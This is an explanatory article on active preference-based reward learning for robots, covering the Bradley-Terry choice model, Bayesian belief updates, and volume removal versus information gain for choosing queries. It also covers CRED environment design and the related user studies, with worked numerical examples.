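# Active preference-based reward learning in robotics: the work of Sadigh, Bıyık and colleagues

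## How a robot learns a reward from comparisons

Active preference-based reward learning is a way of teaching a robot what a person wants. The robot shows the person two possible behaviours, such as two ways of passing another car, and the person picks the better one. After each answer, the robot revises its estimate of the person's preferences and chooses what to show next. The method is called "active" because it chooses its questions, whereas a passive method would learn from whatever comparisons were available. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues set out a version for machines that move continuously, such as cars and robot arms. Erdem Bıyık, Dorsa Sadigh's first doctoral student at Stanford University, later developed it further with her and others. Their methods differ in how they choose questions, but most use the same model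 of the person and learn from answers in the same way.

### Why ask for comparisons?

A reward function scores a robot's behaviour, with higher numbers for better behaviour. In an example from Bıyık's *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a robot reaching for an object on a desk earns a positive reward for getting close to it and a penalty for hitting an obstacle. Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible, even when that reward is badly written. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) recall two failures in simulation that resulted from this. A robot meant to slide a block across a table learned to slide the whole table, and a car rewarded for high speed learned to spin in circles instead of driving down the road.

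Instead of writing the reward, an engineer can ask a person to demonstrate the task. Inverse reinforcement learning then infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations. The method needs good demonstrations, which are hard to get for an arm with seven joints. The person has to steer the arm with some remote control, which, as Palan and colleagues point out, often has fewer degrees of freedom than the arm. Bıyık adds that habits and biases affect what people demonstrate. In risky situations, people tend to be consistently cautious or consistently risk-seeking, even when another action would serve them better.

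Another problem is that even people who drive competently may not want a car to drive like them. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested this with 15 students in a driving simulator. Each student first drove a 9.6-mile course and, in a later session, rode as a passenger in simulated autonomous cars with four driving styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another participant's. The experimenters changed the scenery and the order of the tasks so that nobody would recognise their own driving. The students tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own. They also tended to think that the style they preferred was theirs, although the style they identified as their own had little to do with how they had actually driven.

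Fifteen students, twelve of them under 25, are a narrow sample. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *what driving behavior passengers want from self driving cars* reports that a later survey of 352 people at Florida Atlantic University also found a preference for cars that behave like a less aggressive version of human drivers. However, Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* reports that people who trusted AI and self-driving cars wanted a car that matched their own driving. The survey relied on people's descriptions of how they drive, which the simulator study gives some reason to distrust.

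People can give numerical ratings without using a joystick or steering wheel, but Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) argue in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that people cannot reliably assign a reward value to a robot's action. It is much easier to say which of two lane changes was better than to decide whether one deserves a six or a seven. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) gives a similar reason for using comparisons: people often find it easier to rank behaviours than to demonstrate an ideal one.

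A comparison, however, carries very little information. A demonstration contains an action for every time step, whereas a choice between two options yields at most one bit. Even with perfect answers, a robot would need ten comparisons to single out one reward function from a thousand candidates. Palan and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and information. Their system uses demonstrations to narrow the range of possible rewards, then comparisons to refine the estimate. In a test with 15 people and a seven-joint arm, participants rated the resulting robot as better at the task than one that had learned from demonstrations alone. However, Bıyık notes that there was no evidence that people found the combined method easier to use. This is only weak evidence against the claim that comparisons are easy, since the combined method still required a demonstration.

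### Trajectories, features and weights

A trajectory, written ξ, is a finite sequence of states and actions, such as five steps of a car's motion. A feature is a number that the software computes from a trajectory. In their driving simulation, Sadigh and colleagues used five features, which covered distance from the road's edges, lane keeping, speed, heading along the road and closeness to another car. If Φ(ξ) is the list of feature values for a trajectory, its reward is

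R(ξ) = w·Φ(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + w_dΦ_d(ξ).

The reward weights w represent how strongly the person wants more or less of each feature. The robot can compute Φ but has to learn w.

This linear form keeps the problem small, since five features mean only five unknown numbers, but it strongly limits which preferences the robot can learn. The engineer picks the features in advance, and the robot can't learn a preference about anything the features leave out, however many questions a person answers. A linear reward also can't favour a moderate speed over both a low and a high one unless the engineer builds that into the feature, for instance by measuring the squared gap between the car's speed and the speed limit. Some of Bıyık and Sadigh's later work uses nonlinear rewards for this reason.

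Multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every trajectory's reward by that number and leaves the ranking unchanged, so the preferences depend only on the direction of w. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore restrict w to the unit ball, where ‖w‖ ≤ 1. The ball contains vectors in every direction, so the robot does not need to search an unbounded space.

### The choice model

A preference query shows the person two trajectories, ξ_A first and ξ_B second. In the driving simulation both started from the same state and the other car made the same moves in each, so that only the behaviour in question differed. Let ψ = Φ(ξ_A) − Φ(ξ_B) be the difference between their features. A person who never erred would choose the first trajectory whenever w·ψ was positive. Real people sometimes get it wrong, especially when the options are nearly equal, and the choice model allows for this with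 a logistic curve:

P(first | w) = exp(R(ξ_A)) / [exp(R(ξ_A)) + exp(R(ξ_B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−w·ψ)].

When two trajectories have equal rewards, the chance of choosing the first is one half. It rises to 0.73 when the first trajectory's reward is higher by 1, and to 0.95 when it is higher by 3. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. It extends to queries with more than two options, where each option's chance is proportional to the exponential of its reward. The model is still standard. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) uses it for robot arms and notes that the same class of algorithms works for large language models.

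Doubling w doubles every difference in reward. This doesn't change the person's ranking, which depends only on the direction of w, but under the logistic curve it makes their answers more consistent. Bıyık handles consistency with a separate "rationality coefficient" that multiplies the reward. At zero the person answers at random, and at large values they hardly ever make a mistake.

Another assumption is that people take every feature into account and err only because the totals are close. Someone watching two videos of a robot carrying coffee may not notice how near the cup came to a bystander. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, keep the linear reward, the unit ball and the logistic curve, but they give each feature its own coefficient, which drops to zero if the person ignores that feature. They also have the robot tell people which features to look at. In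 their user study, these explanations significantly improved the reward the robot recovered, so inattention does seem to cause errors in practice.

### From answers to a belief

The robot does not settle on a single w. It keeps a belief, a probability distribution p(w) over the possible weights, which starts out uniform over the unit ball. After an answer, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

p(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) · p(w).

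The update raises the probability of weights that made the answer likely and lowers the probability of the rest. Multiplying the likelihoods of several answers assumes that each answer depends only on the current query and on w. This assumption fails if the person changes their mind partway through.

After twenty answers, the belief is a product of twenty logistic curves over a ball in several dimensions. The robot can easily compute the belief's height at any one point, up to an unknown constant, but averaging over the whole belief requires an integral that has no convenient formula. The robot therefore represents the belief by a set of samples, which it draws with a Metropolis algorithm. The algorithm starts at some w and proposes a small random step. If the belief is higher at the new point, it moves there. If the belief is lower, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new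 height to the old, and otherwise it stays put and records the old point again. The unknown constant cancels in this ratio. Over many steps, the recorded points concentrate where the belief is high.

Sampling is practical because the logarithm of the belief is concave, so the belief has no separate peaks for the random walk to miss. Sampling also turns any average over the belief into a sum, which the software can differentiate when it searches for the next query. Bıyık and Sadigh used 1,000 samples. To speed up the sampling, they replaced the logistic curve with a simpler function, which for the answer "first" is min(1, exp(w·ψ)). This function equals 1 for weights that agree with the answer and falls exponentially as weights disagree more.

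### An example with four weight vectors

Suppose the reward has two features, a car's average speed and its distance from other cars, and the robot holds four equally likely samples of the weights a person might give them. Two samples are both (0.71, 0.71), which describes a person who likes both speed and distance. The third, (−0.71, 0.71), describes someone who likes distance but wants to go slowly, and the fourth, (−0.71, −0.71), describes someone who wants to go slowly and stay close to other cars.

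In query 1, the first trajectory exceeds the second by 3.1 in speed, and they are equal in distance, so ψ = (3.1, 0). For the first two samples, w·ψ = 0.71 × 3.1 ≈ 2.2, and the logistic curve gives a 0.9 chance of the answer "first". For the other two, w·ψ ≈ −2.2 and the chance is 0.1. The person answers "first". The robot then multiplies each sample's old probability, 0.25, by its chance of producing that answer, and divides each product by their sum, 0.5, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

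| Weight vector | Chance of "first" | Belief before | Belief after "first" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| (−0.71, 0.71) | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| (−0.71, −0.71) | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

After this answer, the robot assigns most of the probability to weight vectors that favor speed. The answer does not distinguish between the last two vectors, which differ only in their weight on distance. The robot would need a comparison between trajectories that differ in distance to tell them apart.

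To measure progress in simulations, researchers invent a true weight vector, let a simulated person answer according to it, and check how close the robot gets. The alignment score is the cosine of the angle between the true weights and the robot's estimate ŵ, for which Bıyık and Sadigh take the mean of the belief:

m = (w_true · ŵ) / (‖w_true‖ ‖ŵ‖).

A score of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular, and −1 that they are opposed. If the true weights in the example are (0.71, 0.71), the score rises from 0.71 before the query to just under 1 after it, even though the robot still assigns a 10% probability to the person wanting to go slowly. Sadigh and colleagues had used a stricter version, which averages the cosine over the whole belief. By that measure, the same answer raises the score from 0.25 to 0.85. A score near 1 for the mean therefore does not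 imply that the robot is certain, and scores from the two papers are not directly comparable. With real people, w_true is unknown, so researchers have to ask participants what they think of the resulting behaviour.

### Which trajectories should the robot show?

Active learning from comparisons predates 2017. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) already used a linear score over trajectories. The system showed an expert one new behaviour at a time, and the expert ranked it against the best one so far. With a computer program as the expert, applying a fixed criterion, the system matched inverse reinforcement learning after about 15 rankings on two standard test problems, balancing a cancer drug's benefit against its toxicity and driving an underpowered car up a hill. Akrour and colleagues wanted a good policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and cared about the score's accuracy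 only because it helped them find one.

In the same year, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli published *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. Their software kept a probability distribution over policies, drew two policies from it, and ran both briefly from the same starting state. Under one rule, the software asked the expert to compare the two runs if they differed enough. Under another, it generated many candidate pairs and chose the one for which the expert's answer was expected to change the distribution most. On four benchmark problems, again with an automated expert, active selection could be substantially more efficient than random selection.

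In both systems, the candidate policies produced the trajectories that people compared. Sadigh and colleagues instead proposed computing each query from scratch, by searching for the pair of trajectories whose answer should remove the most volume from the belief. For a car, a query consists of a starting state, the other car's movements and two sequences of actions. These all vary continuously and must obey the physics of driving, so a fixed list of ready-made pairs covers little of the space. *CRED* (2026) still lists generating good trajectory pairs as a major challenge for active preference learning.

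## Choosing queries by volume removal

In Sadigh and colleagues' 2017 method, the robot chooses every part of a query: the scenario (the starting state and the other car's actions) and the two action sequences for the car that the person is judging. If each car has two controls, steering and acceleration, a sequence of five time steps takes ten numbers, so the three sequences take thirty, not counting the starting state. Searching this space requires a way to score each query.

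### Scoring a query

When the robot updates its belief after an answer, it multiplies by chances that never exceed 1, so the belief can only shrink until the robot rescales it. The volume removed is the mass that disappears before this rescaling. If the person answers "first", it is

E[1 − P(first | w)],

where E stands for the average over the robot's current belief. The answer "second" removes E[1 − P(second | w)]. The robot can't know in advance which answer it will get, so it scores a query by the smaller of the two amounts and looks for the query with the highest score:

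max min { E[1 − P(first | w)], E[1 − P(second | w)] }.

Whatever the person answers, the query then removes at least as much volume as its score.

The average of P(first | w) over the belief is the probability p that the robot assigns to the answer "first". "First" therefore removes 1 − p of the volume and "second" removes p, so the less likely answer removes more. The smaller of p and 1 − p is at most one half, which it reaches only when p = 0.5. In effect, the robot looks for a question for which it assigns equal probability to both answers.

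In the example with four weight vectors, query 1 compares two trajectories that differ only in speed. In query 2, the speeds are equal and the first trajectory's distance from other cars is 3.1 greater than the second's, so ψ = (0, 3.1).

| Weight vector | Chance of "first", query 1 | Chance of "first", query 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| (−0.71, 0.71) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
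| (−0.71, −0.71) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average, p | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Score, the smaller of p and 1 − p | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The robot asks query 1, and the person answers "first". The robot now assigns a probability of 0.82 to getting the same answer again, so repeating the query would score only 0.18. Query 2 would score 0.14, because 95% of the robot's belief is now on the vectors that favour distance. Since each answer changes the scores, the robot has to search for the best query again every time.

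The two answers can also be equally likely because the person has no preference. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues showed in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) that, under the logistic choice model, a pair of identical trajectories also gets the top score.

### Building trajectories that a car can drive

The robot must choose a ψ that is the difference between the features of two trajectories the car could drive in the same scenario. A car that speeds up sharply, for example, may have no way to avoid getting closer to the car ahead. Sadigh and colleagues therefore have the optimizer adjust the scenario and the actions instead of ψ itself. A model of the car's dynamics computes each state from the previous state and the actions, so every permitted sequence of actions gives a physically feasible trajectory. The software computes the features from the two trajectories, then ψ, and finally the score.

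To improve a query, the optimizer needs to know how the score changes when it alters an action slightly. With M samples standing in for the belief, the average in the score becomes a sum:

E[1 − P(first | w)] ≈ (1/M) Σᵢ [1 − P(first | wᵢ)].

The samples stay fixed during optimization, so the software can calculate the slope of each term in the sum with respect to ψ. The chain rule then gives the slope with respect to every steering and acceleration command. Bıyık and Sadigh describe solving the problem with a quasi-Newton method, which uses the slope to climb and estimates the curvature from how the slope has changed over recent steps.

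Sampling stays manageable because the belief remains log-concave (its logarithm is concave) however many questions the person answers. The uniform distribution over the unit ball and the logistic curve are both log-concave, and so is any product of log-concave functions. The simpler function that replaces the logistic curve saves more time because it is highest at w = 0 whatever the answer, so the sampler can start there without first searching for the belief's peak.

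Log-concavity doesn't help with the search for a query, because the score isn't a concave function of the actions. The optimizer can stop at a local optimum that is much worse than the best query.

### What the guarantee covers

Ideally, the robot would plan its whole sequence of questions in advance, with a different follow-up for each possible answer. Bıyık and Sadigh note that finding the optimal queries is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm for it is known. The 2017 method is greedy, meaning that it picks the best next question without considering the ones after it.

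Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, proved that a greedy choice is competitive with the best possible plan if returns diminish, so that the expected benefit of a step never grows as more observations come in. Sadigh and colleagues applied this result to the removed volume. If OPT_k is the volume that the best strategy removes with k queries, then l greedy queries remove, on average, at least

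(1 − e^(−l/k)) · OPT_k.

The greedy robot removes at least 63% as much volume as the best strategy does with the same number of queries. To reach 95%, it needs about three times as many queries (a factor of ln(20)), or about 30 if the best strategy used 10.

Golovin and Krause's result applies to a robot that maximizes the expected volume removed, whereas Sadigh and colleagues maximize the smaller of two volumes. The proof can still use the result because both rules rank queries in the same order. The expected volume is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p), which grows as p approaches one half, as does the smaller of p and 1 − p. In the example, the expected volumes are 0.5 for query 1 and 0.42 for query 2.

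The guarantee assumes that people's errors follow the logistic curve and that the robot uses the same curve for its updates, but the algorithm uses the simpler function instead. It also doesn't account for errors from sampling or from the optimizer getting stuck. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't make strict claims about convergence. Even a perfect optimizer might make little progress if no pair of drivable trajectories divides the belief well. The guarantee would still hold, because the best strategy would make little progress too.

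A 95% guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. Ten perfectly balanced queries would leave 1/1,024 of the original volume, or about 0.1%. A robot that removes 95% as much volume leaves about 5%, roughly fifty times more. To guarantee that no more than 0.2% remained, it would need about 70 queries. The greedy method may do far better in practice than this worst-case bound, but only experiments can show whether it does.

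### The driving simulation

Sadigh and colleagues tested the method in a simulated road scene with two cars. One feature measured closeness to the other car as a bell-shaped function of distance, stretched along the direction of travel so that a gap ahead counted differently from the same gap to the side. A simulated person answered every query without error.

The researchers compared the full method with two simpler ones. The non-active version picked a scenario at random, drew two weight vectors from the current belief and computed the best trajectory for each. It still used what the robot had learned, so it was a stronger baseline than a pair of random trajectories would have been. The non-synthesis version searched for a good query, as the full method did, but only within a set sampled in advance.

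The full method came significantly closer to the true weights than either alternative. Paired t-tests gave t(1999) = 122.4 against the non-active version and t(1999) = 35.4 against the non-synthesis version. These values are large partly because there were 2,000 pairs of measurements. Adjusted for sample size, the average advantage was about 2.7 standard deviations of the paired differences over the non-active version and 0.8 over the non-synthesis version. Choosing questions actively therefore improved the estimates much more than synthesizing them did.

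A further test helps explain the smaller advantage. The researchers let the algorithms choose the feature difference ψ directly, without finding two trajectories that produced it. Active selection still helped, but synthesis no longer did better than choosing from a fixed set. With five features, ψ has only five components, so a sampled set can cover the space well, and searching a list avoids local optima. Synthesis was useful when the robot had to find real trajectories in a much larger space.

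Synthesizing queries doesn't always work better than choosing them from a sampled set. Bıyık and Sadigh later tested the 2017 method, which synthesizes queries, on five simulated tasks. It did poorly on two of them, landing a spacecraft and tossing a ball into a basket. Methods that chose from 500,000 sampled pairs of trajectories did better. Bıyık and Sadigh suspected that the optimizer had been getting stuck in local optima.

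Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, used volume removal to choose from a prepared set of queries instead of synthesizing them. They generated 7,000 driving queries from 40 environments and 19 plausible reward functions, having discarded others such as those that encouraged crashes. Each trajectory was optimal for one of these reward functions, so people compared two sensible ways of driving. The robot also asked which feature was most responsible for the person's choice, and it selected queries by the volume that the answers to both questions were expected to remove. In simulations with 20 true weight vectors, the extra question made learning faster. In a study with real people, participants preferred the driving learned this way to driving learned from comparisons alone.

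Synthesized trajectories can look odd because the score does not measure whether anyone would drive that way. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) makes this objection to optimizing actions directly, and likewise uses trajectories that are optimal for different weight vectors. This leaves the robot fewer queries to choose from, but people may find them easier to interpret.

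Researchers still use both approaches. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) presents one method that picks pairs from a fixed dataset and another that generates new pairs with the controller learned so far. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026), Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues argue for generating queries because evaluating a pool of candidates takes a lot of computation. Their method searches a continuous space for the most informative query. They assume that people answer less reliably when two options are nearly identical or completely different. They tested the method on tasks that included tuning a simulated mobile robot's controller.

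### Ten questions for real people

Sadigh and colleagues also ran a usability study to find out whether people could train the system to drive in a way they liked. Each person answered 10 queries. The robot started from a reference distribution instead of a uniform belief, and adjusted it to that person's answers.

Each participant then rated, on a seven-point scale, driving trajectories from three sets of weights: the learned weights, a slightly altered version and a strongly altered version. The strongly altered version tested whether the learned weights were better than quite different ones. The slightly altered version was a harder test because it checked whether a small change could improve on the learned weights. Participants favoured the driving from the learned weights.

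However, most participants ended up with very similar weights, so the study didn't show that the robot had adapted to individuals. Sadigh and colleagues blamed the limits of their features and simulator. The shared starting belief could also have contributed, since ten answers may not be enough to move far from it. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Bıyık and Sadigh later asked 10 people 150 queries each and the driving weights were again similar. They suggested that the task mostly captured ordinary driving, which people agree on.

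The comparison with altered weights was inconclusive because a participant might have liked another person's weights just as much as their own. The researchers also didn't ask people to rate driving based on the starting distribution alone, which would have shown how much the ten answers added.

### Choosing the environment with CRED

Sadigh and colleagues had the robot design the scenario because a preference may not be visible in every situation. On an empty road, for instance, the robot can't learn how much distance a passenger wants from other cars. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies a similar idea to demonstrations. The learner picks the environments in which an expert performs the task, because even unlimited demonstrations in one environment may not identify the reward.

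Yi-Shiuan Tung and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder brought this idea back to comparisons in *CRED*, published in March 2026. Their robot maintains a belief over linear reward weights, as in the 2017 method. But it scores queries by information gain, which is the expected reduction in its uncertainty about the weights. It also searches in two stages, because changing the environment changes which trajectories are possible.

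For a given environment, the robot draws weight vectors from its belief and keeps a subset that point in very different directions. For each vector in the subset, it computes the trajectory that would be best if that vector were the person's true reward. It then selects the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain. The 2017 paper's non-active baseline built its trajectories in much the same way, but used the first two vectors it drew instead of comparing pairs.

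An outer search chooses the environment. The software can't calculate how information gain changes with, say, the position of a laptop on a table, so it uses Bayesian optimization. It fits a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, to the environments it has tried, then tries one where the predicted gain is high or very uncertain. The method takes a lot of computation because every trial requires a new set of trajectories. An earlier version, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), also notes that training a policy for each weight vector can take a long time.

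Tung and colleagues tested CRED with 10 simulated users on three tasks. The robot could vary the wind when landing a spacecraft, the positions of objects on a table when an arm carried coffee over it, and the street surfaces along a delivery route. The final correlation between true and learned rewards was 0.998 for the lander, 0.979 for the table and 0.906 for the route. Removing either the environment search or the trajectories based on sampled weights made learning slower or less accurate. Picking environments at random was usually worse too, but on the delivery route, random trajectories in random environments did about as well as CRED. Those trajectories didn't have to reach the destination, so they covered a wider range of features.

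The user study compared CRED with two other methods. One chose from random trajectories in random environments. The other followed the best policy for the robot's average estimate of the weights, with some random exploration. The 25 participants, aged 20 to 39, answered six queries per task and saw the trajectories as arrows drawn over a picture of the scene.

| Median result | CRED | Random trajectories and environments | Policy from average weights |
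|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with true reward, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with true reward, delivery route | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

CRED's advantages were statistically significant, except for its advantage in accuracy over random trajectories and environments on the table task. The medians in that comparison were far apart, but both methods had a few outliers, possibly from participants who hadn't followed the instructions.

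Tung and colleagues didn't compare CRED with the 2017 approach of optimizing the scenario and actions together. They argue that direct optimization often gets stuck in local optima, but they didn't test whether their two-stage search does better. They told participants what to prefer: the arm should avoid passing over electronics, and the delivery robot should avoid asphalt. This gave them a true reward to measure against, which Sadigh and colleagues had lacked. It also meant everyone taught the robot the same preferences, so the study couldn't show whether CRED picks up differences between people.

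## Information gain and questions people can answer

*Asking Easy Questions*, by Bıyık and colleagues, opens with a household robot that has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally plausible. Using volume removal, the robot would split the range in half by asking whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which nobody could tell apart. Volume removal favours questions with unpredictable answers, but an answer can be unpredictable because the robot doesn't know what the person wants, or because the person has no clear preference between the options. The robot only learns something in the first case, so a good score for choosing questions must differ between the two cases.

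### Why identical trajectories get the top score

If a query shows the same trajectory twice, then ψ = 0, so w·ψ = 0 for every weight vector w. The logistic curve therefore gives p = 0.5, and the query gets the highest possible score, 0.5.

The proof extends to queries with K options, which the robot scores by the expected volume removed. If the robot assigns probability p_k to option k, this volume is 1 − Σ p_k². Because the probabilities add up to 1, the volume is largest when they are all equal, as they are when the K trajectories are identical.

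The robot learns nothing from the answer to such a trivial query, because the update halves the belief everywhere and rescaling doubles it again. In the example with four weight vectors, after the person answers "first" to query 1, queries 1 and 2 both score less than 0.2, while query 3, which shows two identical trajectories, still scores 0.5. A robot with a perfect optimizer would therefore keep asking query 3 forever.

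A robot that asks only trivial queries removes as much volume as any strategy can, so it can satisfy the 2017 guarantee without learning anything. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), Bıyık, Losey and colleagues acknowledge that one can infer little about learning from the guarantee, because it concerns the belief before rescaling.

Volume removal had nevertheless worked in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the optimizer's tendency to stop at local optima, where the two trajectories still differed, before it reached a trivial query.

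Palan and colleagues and the 2017 paper used a simpler function in place of the logistic curve, which may also have helped volume removal. For identical trajectories, this function equals 1 whichever answer the person gives, so the query removes no volume and gets the lowest possible score. The theorem holds for the logistic curve but not for this approximation. Bıyık and colleagues specify the logistic curve for their 2019 experiments, so their results may make volume removal look worse than the earlier version was.

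### Subtracting the person's uncertainty

Information gain, the expected reduction in the robot's uncertainty about w, measures uncertainty by entropy, in bits. For a question with two answers, one of which has probability p, the entropy is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit when p = 0.5, 0.47 bits when p = 0.9, and 0 when the answer is certain.

The information that an answer carries about the weights equals the information that the weights carry about the answer. The robot can therefore calculate the gain from the answer's entropy:

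I = h(p) − E[h(P(first | w))].

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the person's own uncertainty, which is what would remain if the robot knew the person's weights, averaged over its belief about those weights. A query scores well if the robot can't predict the answer but the person, whatever their weights, would answer confidently.

In query 1, each of the four weight vectors gives one answer a probability of 0.9, so the person's uncertainty is 0.47 bits. The robot assigns both answers equal probability, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. The information gain is the difference, 0.53 bits.

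| Query, before any answers | Volume-removal score | Robot's uncertainty (bits) | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: different speeds | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 2: different distances | 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 3: identical trajectories | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Calculating the gain from the belief gives the same result. The example has three distinct weight vectors, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and an entropy of 1.5 bits. The answer "first" to query 1 reduces the entropy to 0.57 bits, and "second" reduces it to 1.37 bits. The average is 0.97 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits.

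Information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal because both scores use the same probabilities, P(first | wᵢ) for each of the M samples.

However, the score only measures how easy a question is under an assumed choice model. Under the logistic curve, a question is easy when the two rewards are far apart, but a person may still struggle if the videos are long or the relevant difference is hard to see. The curve also implies that people become more reliable as the rewards move apart, whereas Nadagouda and colleagues assume that people become less reliable when the options are completely different. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of the choice model limits their method.

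### "About Equal" answers

A person who sees no difference between two trajectories can only guess if they have to pick one. Bıyık and colleagues therefore added a third answer, "About Equal", and a parameter δ for the smallest difference that a person notices:

P(first | w) = 1 / [1 + exp(δ − w·ψ)]

P(second | w) = 1 / [1 + exp(δ + w·ψ)]

P(equal | w) = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(first | w) · P(second | w).

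When δ = 0, the probability of answering "About Equal" is zero and the model is the ordinary logistic curve. Bıyık and colleagues set δ = 1, so a person whose reward is the same for both trajectories answers "About Equal" with probability 0.46. That probability falls to 0.10 when the rewards differ by 3.

The extra answer also helps volume removal. When the trajectories are identical, the three answers now have probabilities of 0.27, 0.27 and 0.46, so this trivial query no longer maximizes the expected volume removed. It still comes close, at 0.64 against a maximum of 0.67, and it reaches the maximum when δ = ln 2, or about 0.69, because the three answers are then equally likely. Its information gain is zero for any value of δ.

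An "About Equal" answer is informative when the trajectories differ, because it suggests that w·ψ is close to zero. In simulations, using these answers instead of discarding them sped up learning on three of four tasks. The option also helped when the robot had to estimate a person's δ along with the weights.

### When to stop asking

Each question takes the person's time. Bıyık and colleagues let the designer assign a query a cost c(Q), in the same units as the information gain I. The robot searches for the query with the largest value of I − c(Q) and stops asking if even that value is negative. They present a theorem that this is the best time to stop.

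Their proof relies on the claim that a query can't be expected to yield more information after other queries are answered than it would now. If every query's cost already exceeds its expected information gain, no series of further queries can be worthwhile.

The claim is true for a query the robot fixes in advance, because the expectation averages over all the earlier answers. But the robot picks each query after receiving the previous answer, and one particular answer can make a later query much more valuable.

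The example provides a counterexample. After the answer "first" to query 1, the robot assigns 90% to the vector that favours both speed and distance, and 5% to each of the other two. Suppose it can now show trajectories so different that people never make a mistake. A question about speed would gain h(0.1) = 0.47 bits, the most that any question with two answers can gain here, and one about distance would gain h(0.05) = 0.29 bits. According to the theorem, the robot should stop asking if each question costs 0.5 bits.

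Instead, the robot could ask about speed and follow up with the distance question only if the person prefers going slowly. That answer has a 10% chance and would leave two equally likely vectors, so the follow-up would gain one bit. The plan gains 0.47 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.57 bits on average and has an average cost of 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.55, so asking is slightly better than stopping. Stopping would lose more if the unlikely answer left many more possibilities.

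The other half of the theorem still holds, so if a question's expected gain exceeds its cost, asking it is better than stopping. The rule can make a robot stop too early, but it never makes the robot ask a question whose cost exceeds its expected gain.

### Is greedy selection still safe?

The 2019 paper also contains a guarantee for greedy selection, which chooses the most informative query at each step, but this guarantee has the same gap. It relies on a classic result about choosing a fixed set of items, which applies to a robot that picks all its questions before hearing any answers. The proof for a robot that adapts to answers would need adaptive submodularity, the condition behind the 2017 guarantee, under which no answer can raise a later query's expected gain. In the counterexample, one answer raises the distance question's expected gain from 0.29 bits to 1 bit. In the journal article,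 Bıyık and colleagues drop the greedy guarantee because information gain lacks this property, but they keep the stopping theorem and its proof.

Greedy selection can do very badly in related problems. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, construct a case in which hypotheses come in pairs and the learner only has to find the pair containing the true one. One test shows which member of its pair the true hypothesis is, but not which pair it belongs to. Other tests each give one binary digit of the pair's number, but flip it for one of the two members, so they are useless until the learner has run the first test. None of these tests gives any information about the pair on its own, so a greedy learner checks the pairs one by one instead. With 1,024 hypotheses, ten tests are enough, but the greedy learner needs about 256 on average.

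This case doesn't transfer directly to learning reward weights. Golovin and colleagues measure information about the pairs, whereas the robot measures it about individual weight vectors. The choice model also makes a person's answers independent once w is fixed, so no hidden factor like the pair member makes two questions useful only in combination. But noise can also make greedy selection fail. *Sequential Information Maximization* (Chen, Hassani and colleagues, 2015) ties its results on greedy selection to a condition on how well the noisy observations can be separated, and gives examples in which the separation is too small for the greedy method to pick informative tests.

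### Simulations and user studies

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks: a simple linear system, driving, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching with a Fetch robot arm. They drew 100 true weight vectors for each task and let the robot choose from 500,000 random queries. Information gain learned faster on all four tasks, with or without the "About Equal" option. Searching a fixed list removes the local optima that may have helped volume removal, but information gain also did better when the researchers optimized over continuous actions on three of the tasks.

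The simulated people made significantly fewer mistakes with information gain than with volume removal, especially on the early questions, but only slightly fewer than with random questions. Much of the difference in ease between the two methods may therefore come from volume removal choosing unusually hard questions.

Golovin and colleagues had found something similar in 2010. They simulated people choosing between lotteries, with errors that followed a logistic curve, and tried to identify which of four economic theories described each person. Picking the question with the least predictable answer, which amounts to volume removal when there are two answers, did significantly worse than picking at random, while information gain did better.

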